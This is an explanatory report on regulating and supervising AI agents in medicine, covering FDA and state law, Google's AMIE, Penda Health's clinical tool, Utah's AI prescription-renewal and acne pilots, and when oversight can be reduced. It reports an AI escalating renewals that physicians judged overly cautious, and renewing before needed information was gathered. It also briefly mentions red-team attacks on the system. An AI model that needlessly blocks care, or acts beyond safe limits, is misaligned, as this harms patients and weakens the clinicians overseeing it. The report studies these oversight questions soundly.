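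The booking agent must make one clinical judgement, which is to recognise a possible heart attack, but this resembles the urgent alerts that the FDA regulates most closely. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks how to treat tools that escalate care. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. An agent that passes on every mention of chest pain is easier to defend as call routing than one that weighs symptoms against one another. A company shouldn't avoid this regulatory problem by letting its agent ignore symptoms.

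Device status imposes duties but does not ban a product. In June 2026, the start-up UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. Formal rules for such products may take years. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagree widely.

### State laws on titles, therapy and insurance

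State laws add limits that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits an AI system from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing its care or advice. The ban covers advertising and the system's own output, so a clinic that calls its agent "Nurse Ava" is taking a legal risk. The law does not limit what the agent may conclude.

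California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own history. An insurer's AI agent can still collect the records and check that a form is complete.

Illinois restricts AI in therapy at an earlier point than diagnosis. A limit at diagnosis wouldn't work there because the conversation is itself the treatment. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and, with the client's consent, for notes on recorded sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with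 clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

### The European Union

EU law has no general exemption for software whose recommendations a clinician can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held, under the earlier device rules, that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions was a medical device. In the US, the FDA lists such checks among the functions it doesn't regulate as devices.

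The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment, as well as systems for emergency patient triage. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. For medical devices, these duties were due to apply from August 2027 under the Act as passed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. The next month, it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements and easing the classification of software. Device law therefore remains the main constraint on a diagnostic agent in Europe.

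### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google has built and tested a medical system that does not give patients a diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients by text. Their version takes a history and sends its conclusions to a physician, but gives the patient no individual advice. It consists of three agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now well out of date.

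The first agent interviews the patient. It asks about symptoms, medicines, and medical and family history, and updates a summary before each reply. Once it has enough information, it privately lists possible diagnoses and asks questions that help tell them apart. It then reads its summary back to the patient, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the case.

The second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds a diagnosis or a personal recommendation, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. The third agent writes a four-part clinical note (the patient's account, measurable findings, likely diagnoses and a plan), then drafts a message to the patient.

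The physician sees the full conversation, the note and the draft message on one screen. She can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The agent starts diagnosing midway through the interview, so the design limits only what it discloses. Software enforces part of that limit by holding the draft message until the physician releases it. During the conversation, however, the limit depends on one model detecting advice in another model's text.

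In a randomised study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went once to AMIE, once to a physician with up to about five years' experience, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

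| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Danger signs covered, on average | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-ranked diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

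The comparison disadvantages the clinicians, who rarely interview patients by text and had no training in holding back a diagnosis. The first row also relies on one rater's judgment of each conversation. When three raters labelled advice in earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time. None of AMIE's replies in the study definitely contained advice, but some were borderline. In one, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. When another patient asked if her problem could be cancer, AMIE declined to discuss possibilities.

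Reviewing a case from AMIE took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But physicians' edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of AMIE's cases and reduced it in 21.7%. The panel judged the physician's final decision appropriate in only half of the cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of what makes a good note.

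The physicians reliably corrected details that AMIE had invented or misremembered, and such errors can matter. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician can also phone the patient and take legal responsibility for the decision, and a rating of her edits would not measure either of these.

This design doesn't solve the chest pain problem, because a physician may not read the note until hours after the patient needed an ambulance. Reviewers in the study also complained that they had too few ways to escalate a case. Mo, a chat agent from the health company Alan, comes closer to live supervision. A doctor rates each of its replies within 15 minutes, and Alan excludes high-risk conversations. Fifteen minutes is still too long to wait during a heart attack, so both designs need a separate emergency route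 that works without review.

### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

AMIE was tested with actors playing patients. The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, where the AI advises clinicians and never speaks to patients. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship.

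Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever she finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that she may ignore, or a red alert that she must read before continuing. She still makes every decision. Penda chose the timing after finding that clinicians had trouble accepting advice once they had explained the plan to the patient.

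*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that clinicians without the tool made one in roughly a third of visits. The share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so clinicians also seem to have learned from using it.

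Several authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, which supplied the model. The reviewers also judged care from written notes, so a tool that improves the notes could make care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later randomised trial tested the effect on patients more rigorously. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. ReachMD reports that 52 clinical officers had the AI and 51 used the same record system without it. Expert reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the AI, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, according to epocrates, a reference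 service for clinicians.

The trial leaves open whether the tool helps patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. With about 4,850 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Fourteen days is also too short to show the value of some diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

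The trial also shows why the clinician's decision matters. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and found no serious harm linked to the tool. That is a good record for advice a clinician can reject, but if an agent had acted on all 1,000 alerts by itself, up to 100 of its actions might have been unsafe or inappropriate.

### Should AI diagnose without a clinician?

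Supporters of autonomous diagnosis can point to AMIE's accuracy and to how rarely physicians' edits improved its diagnoses. Earlier tests used actors, but in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed real patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic and safely presented possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although AMIE couldn't see the patients' records. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO system outperformed generalist physicians in a controlled simulation and chose cheaper tests.

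They also argue that many patients have no clinician to compare the AI with. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, a company blog that favours the change, reports that about 71 million Americans live in areas short of primary care. It also cites a study that found no practising cardiologist in 46% of US counties. For someone who would otherwise wait months or go without care, an agent that is right four times out of five may be a great improvement, and requiring a physician's signature could leave that person without care.

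This argument has support in the US government. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reports that officials are working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors and have backed a Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. One of them, Amy Gleason, became convinced after ChatGPT analysed 16 years of her daughter's medical records and suggested that doctors had diagnosed the wrong illness, which helped her daughter get into a clinical trial. When the article appeared earlier in 2026, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Jewett's *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* reports that some health officials think the government is moving faster than the evidence justifies.

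The accuracy figures are real, but many come from cases that suit a text-based system. In these scenarios, the answer is known and the actor playing the patient can supply every fact needed to reach it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared physicians with several newer models on 150 simulated cases, calls for its own system to be tested in routine clinics. Real patients forget things, and some findings require an examination. The Kenyan officer's AI tool could check her notes, but she had to listen to the infant's chest herself to hear the abnormal sound. Gleason's daughter had 16 years of carefully kept records, which few patients have.

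A high score for a list of possible diagnoses also means less without a clinician. AMIE's full list contained the right answer in 91.7% of the simulated cases, ten percentage points more often than its first choice was correct. A physician can order a test to decide between the possible diagnoses, but a patient alone at home has only the list and may act on the wrong one.

Patients without a doctor have the strongest claim to an exception, but a diagnosis by itself doesn't treat them. Someone in a county without a cardiologist still needs an electrocardiogram, a prescription and a person to notice if the treatment fails. Guardrailed AMIE suggests a less risky way to reach more of these patients, in which the agent takes the history and a physician elsewhere reviews the case in less time than a consultation would take. That still requires some physicians, and where there are none, the argument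 for letting the agent diagnose is much stronger. To test it, researchers would have to compare patients whom an agent diagnosed alone with similar patients on the usual waiting list, and follow both groups long enough to see who got better.

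## Renewing, changing and starting treatment

Many patients with a long-term illness have known their diagnosis for years and need a doctor to write the next prescription. State and federal laws in the US reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has begun to make exceptions for AI. The state's AI office can waive state rules for one company at a time, for a limited period, to see how a product performs. Three companies have agreements to renew existing prescriptions with AI, and a fourth has been allowed to use it to start acne treatment since October 2026.

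Suppose a woman has taken 10 mg of lisinopril a day for two years to control her blood pressure. Renewing her prescription gives her another 90 days of the same tablets. Changing it might mean doubling the dose or switching her to another drug. Starting treatment means prescribing lisinopril to someone who has never taken it. Renewal is the least uncertain of the three, because a doctor has already decided that she needs the drug and two years of use suggest that she tolerates it. Anyone who changes the prescription has to predict how she will respond, and a new patient has no history with the drug.

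Utah's first pilot let an agent renew prescriptions and left everything else to doctors. This division doesn't always match the risk, because renewing some drugs is more dangerous than starting others. Incomplete records can also make it hard to tell a renewal from a change.

### Is renewal a clerical task?

A pharmacist dispenses refills that a doctor has already authorised. Once they run out, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation. Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time, and that renewal requests add unpaid work to doctors' already heavy load. Doctronic, the New York start-up that runs the first pilot, told the state that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Software can probably handle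 renewals that require nothing more from a doctor.

Doctors who object think a proper renewal involves more. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that when patients mention a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

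Renewing a prescription involves a clerical task and a clinical decision. The clerical task is to find the current prescription, copy it and send it to a pharmacy. The clinical decision is whether anything important has changed, which is usually easy to answer. For example, the same dose can become too strong if the patient's kidneys have weakened and clear the drug more slowly. Doctors who renew without checking are skipping a decision that is still necessary.

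Refusing a renewal can also cause harm, since a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, but that figure includes patients who can't afford the drug.

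### What the Doctronic agreement allows

Doctronic and Utah signed their contract in October 2025, and the system went live around the turn of the year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the full procedure. Patients first prove their identity through an outside service, then photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on the label to the verified identity and reads the drug and dose, and the request ends if it can't.

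The system then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for newer prescriptions. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. This keeps some renewals from accidentally changing a patient's treatment. For example, if the woman photographs an old 20 mg bottle but her doctor has since halved the dose, renewing what the label shows would double what she takes.

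Next, the AI takes a history in eight parts:

1. the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and route, such as by mouth
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. side effects and changes in the patient's response
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

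Ordinary software can check the first part against the database, but most of the other parts depend on what the patient remembers and how the model interprets it.

The system must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside clinical guidelines, exceeds a set level of complexity, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing a problem. The agreement doesn't specify the level of complexity. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

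The system can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a drug or change an existing treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, though press reports give 190 or 191. It includes statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers, but also short-term remedies such as loperamide for diarrhoea. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Excluding controlled substances is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An outside team hired to attack the system found possible weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled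 drugs without authorisation.

### The three phases of physician review

Under the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so a rare error could recur many times before anyone sees it.

Sources disagree about what the 250 counts, partly because the rule has changed. The signed text counts patients across the whole pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, a slightly different measure because one patient may renew several drugs. The same page confirms that the state has since amended the rule, so advance review now ends separately for each group of drugs, after 250 filled prescriptions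 in that group and with the office's approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a threshold for each drug class as early as January.

The amendment makes the test much stricter. The signed list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before the whole list can leave advance review. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have left advance review after 250 patients, even if most of those patients took statins and hardly any took blood thinners. The signed agreement still doesn't set a pass mark for any of its measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians.

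Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's initial term ran until October 2026. The state's FAQ page describes any continuation as a new decision and doesn't record one.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate.

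| AI's decision | Physician's judgement | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 65.5% |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 8.7% |

In about one request in 15 (0.72 × 0.09 = 0.065), the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives confirmatory lab results as an example. Such a renewal may well have been harmless, but nobody could confirm that without the missing information.

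The AI seems to separate easy requests from difficult ones. If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the "overly cautious" cases, they considered about 74% of all requests suitable for renewal. A program that approved everything would therefore have matched their judgment 74% of the time, whereas physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That leaves about 2% of all requests in which the AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician did not review the renewals the first had approved.

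Press reports of the results give percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

Even a large sample wouldn't show what happened to the patients. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, and doctors tend to accept a machine's advice. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This suggests the AI's decisions are consistent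 with the reviewers', but two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient.

To measure safety, researchers would have to follow patients whose prescriptions the AI system renewed, count their bleeds, falls, hospital admissions and missed doses, and compare the results with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. After about three months, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but some harms would take longer to appear, and patients may not connect them with a renewal. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits.

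Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. This might reduce the share of requests it escalates unnecessarily, now 8.7%, but could increase the share it is too ready to renew, now 6.5%. The AI office has said it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

### The medical board's objection

Utah didn't consult its medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, before launching the pilot. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, Smith said that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension.

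They mainly argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions. News From The States quotes their warning that patients who keep refilling without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". In June, the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, also wrote to the board (2026), raising concerns about the pilot and urging it to press for strong safeguards.

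On 21 April, the day after the board's letter, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They added that the AI's questions covered the checks the board had listed, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. They also objected that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

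The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since no renewal was reaching a pharmacy on the AI's decision alone. It is less convincing about the later phases, when a physician would see most renewals only after the pharmacy had received them, if at all. The board's objection applies mainly to those phases. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and the next company to propose a new kind of prescribing met with the board before launch.

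### Missing medical records

Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received, but not her blood test results, blood pressure readings or hospital discharge notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that a doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. If an agent renews it, the patient restarts a treatment her doctor has ended, and she won't correct the mistake if she misunderstood the instruction to stop.

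The office considered three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend both, but patients could decline and Doctronic would record their reasons. Option C would leave the rules unchanged. The office recommended Option B. It expected Option A to add little safety, because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. It also warned that Option A would restrict access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It valued the data the pilot would collect under Option B.

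That figure overstates how many patients Option A would have excluded. Someone without a doctor could still have taken the free appointment, so the rule would have excluded only patients who had no retrievable record and refused to speak to a clinician.

The office also argues that patients already get renewals from people who know little about them. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each record, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records. But an emergency refill normally covers patients until they can reach a doctor, while Doctronic's service can replace the visit. The office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

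Its case for Option B depends partly on physicians reviewing every renewal in advance. That protection ends when a drug group moves to the next phase, so before allowing the move, the state should reconsider whether records are needed.

### Blood thinners, steroids and flecainide

The memorandum also proposes tighter rules for several drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns.

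| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Before each renewal, questions about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, interacting drugs and surgery or other invasive procedures, with any "yes" going to a physician; a first supply of 30 days; a physician visit with a kidney test at about day 90; physician review twice a year; current lab results on file |
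| Methylprednisolone and prednisone, which are steroids | No AI renewal of short courses with a falling dose; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |
| Flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat | Removal from the list |

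Repeating a steroid prescription can be wrong even when the drug and dose stay the same. For example, a doctor may prescribe ten days of prednisone, in steadily falling doses, for a severe asthma attack. Repeating that prescription a month later means treating a new attack without examining the patient.

Flecainide can itself cause a dangerous heart rhythm, especially in someone who has had a heart attack since starting it. The state has removed it from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. For the same reason, the office suggested excluding other drugs for irregular heartbeats.

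These proposals undermine the memorandum's argument that limited use of medical records is acceptable because the list already excludes drugs requiring routine lab monitoring. The office now asks for lab results before the AI can renew two kinds of drug, blood thinners and chlorthalidone. The new rules also name three drugs that prevent clots but omit ticagrelor, which is on the signed list and also raises the risk of bleeding. A rule for the whole class would avoid such gaps.

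### Responsibility for a harmful renewal

In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so a patient would have to pay for more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

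The AI office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause, stop denying the relationship for renewals and exempt renewals from the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to have insurance that covers AI or to self-insure.

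Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but that physician may not have seen the request. Under the signed agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician relied on the AI and didn't deal directly with the patient. The patient can still sue, but courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, as Mello explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

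### Nolla Health's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions in Utah. Its system diagnoses acne and starts treatment, neither of which Doctronic's agreement allows. Patients photograph their face from five angles and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, selects one or more treatments and prepares a prescription for a pharmacy.

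HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only eight drugs, all applied to the skin, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Hard stops block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne or a condition that makes the drugs unsuitable.

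For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them weekly. After that, they check at least 10% each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no missed hard stops to move to the next stage. The AI office must also approve the move. In early November, HealthDay described the reduction in oversight as still to come.

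A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, and patients can contact a doctor for free at any time. After a severe reaction or a critical system failure, the whole service goes back to advance review.

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall short of the 95% required of Nolla, although the two systems perform different tasks. The state set a numerical pass mark in the agreement for acne creams but not in the original agreement for a list that includes blood thinners, where a pass mark is more necessary because the drugs are riskier.

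John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, opposes AI practising medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the high standards expected of doctors. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, replies that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, also described acne as comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

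Although the creams are low-risk, software that only scores acne may miss a suspicious mole on a patient's cheek that a dermatologist might notice while examining her. The hard stop for pregnancy also works only if the patient knows she is pregnant and reports it.

### The FDA's position

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA's guidance on decision support treats software that recommends treatment to patients as a medical device, so a system that issues prescriptions to them would seem to be one too. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

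In January 2026, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July, it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This offers Doctronic some reassurance but doesn't formally exempt it. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, has said the agency might leave such products to the states or later require authorisation. Holland & Knight notes that the newer pilots, including Nolla's, also remain subject to the FDA's authority over medical devices.

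### Combining the act with the drug

Starting a skin cream such as azelaic acid can be safer than renewing a heart drug such as flecainide, because the harm from an error is smaller and easier to notice. A patient can see that the cream is reddening her face and stop using it, but if flecainide has become unsafe since her last prescription, she may have no warning before she collapses.

Suppose an agent wrongly starts acne cream for 50 patients in every 1,000, and each has sore skin for two weeks. Another agent wrongly renews flecainide for one patient in every 1,000, and that patient has a cardiac arrest. The acne agent is safer to leave unsupervised, even though it makes 50 times as many errors.

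The type of act still matters for any given drug. A patient who has taken apixaban for three years without bleeding is usually a safer case than someone who has never taken it. A clinic could therefore set a limit for each combination of drug and act.

| Drug | Renewing | Changing | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azelaic acid for acne | Agent acts; physicians check a sample | Agent acts within the approved list | Agent acts after a supervised trial, with hard stops |
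| Lisinopril for blood pressure | Agent acts if recent blood tests and readings are on file | Agent drafts; clinician decides | Agent drafts; clinician decides |
| Apixaban to prevent clots | Agent gathers the facts; clinician approves | Clinician decides | Clinician decides |
| Flecainide for an irregular heartbeat | Clinician decides | Clinician decides | Clinician decides |

The prescribing software can enforce much of this table. For a renewal, it can copy the drug, dose and frequency from the verified prescription so the model never writes them, just as a sales system can insert approved prices. It can reject drugs that aren't on the list and hold back lisinopril if the latest kidney test is more than a year old. It can't determine whether a patient's new cough is a side effect of lisinopril, so a request from a patient with any new symptom should go to a clinician.

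## Whether a good record should earn an agent more authority

In Utah's pilots, physicians check fewer prescriptions as the AI builds a record of good ones. A shop could likewise require a team leader's approval for every refund at first, then drop the requirement after a few good months. Companies treat new employees this way, and checking an agent that is nearly always right takes a lot of reviewers' time.

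The argument for earned authority has three premises:

1. An agent's past performance predicts its future performance.
2. Its record covers the errors that matter.
3. The agent and its setting stay the same.

If all three premises are true, a company gains very little by continuing to approve every action. The premises are much easier to defend for small, frequent errors than for rare, serious ones.

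### Past and future performance

A clerk who has handled 500 refunds correctly probably understands the policy, so her manager can expect her to cope with an unusual case. Agents' skills are less even, so success at one task is weaker evidence about another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's coding agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of AI models, 35% of those that involved launching the training, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

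Results also vary when the task stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the request. A customer service agent with this weakness might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan".

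The best reply is that prediction doesn't require general understanding or identical behaviour. If next month's refund requests resemble last month's, an agent that got 1% of them wrong will probably get about 1% wrong again. An agent also produces a much longer record than a clerk does, and a company can test the agent on the same request a thousand times. This reply works if the company applies the record only to the kind of request it came from.

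### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has handled n independent cases without a serious event. If the chance of such an event in each case is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would have been a piece of luck with odds of less than one in 20.

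| Clean cases | Upper bound on the event rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the record alone can't rule out a rate close to it.

The calculation assumes that the company notices every serious event. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Some losses would never appear in the record because no individual decision was wrong. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello points out that patients who renew without seeing a physician lose an opportunity for preventive care. An agent could renew a prescription correctly for years while nobody checks the patient for other diseases.

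The cases must also be independent. Three thousand refunds under one returns policy don't test how the agent copes with a new policy. If a person reviews each action before it is taken, the company has to count every bad proposal the reviewer stops as a failure by the agent. Otherwise the record measures the agent and the reviewer together, and the company learns little about how the agent would do alone.

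### A refund and a blood thinner

In the earlier refund example, a review costs $3, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the shop never recovers money paid by mistake. Reviewing a $50 refund is worthwhile only if more than 7.5% of such refunds are wrong (3 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 0.075). Forty clean refunds lower the upper bound on the error rate to that level. After 250 clean refunds, the expected loss is at most 60 cents per refund, so the shop can let the agent issue them alone. It should keep the daily cap, because a clean record is little evidence of how the agent would handle a fraud that nobody has tried yet.

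For an agent that renews the blood thinner apixaban, a serious event might be a major bleed caused by a renewal that a careful physician would have refused. If the responsible doctors will accept one such bleed in 10,000 renewals, the agent needs 30,000 renewals without one to show that it meets that limit, 750 times as many cases as the refund agent needs. Utah's threshold of 250 prescriptions per drug group could at best show that the rate is below 1.2%, or 120 bleeds in 10,000 renewals. The true rate is probably much lower, since most renewals are harmless whoever approves them. But Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic thought tens of thousands of patients could use its system in the first year, so even a rate of one in 1,000 would harm many people.

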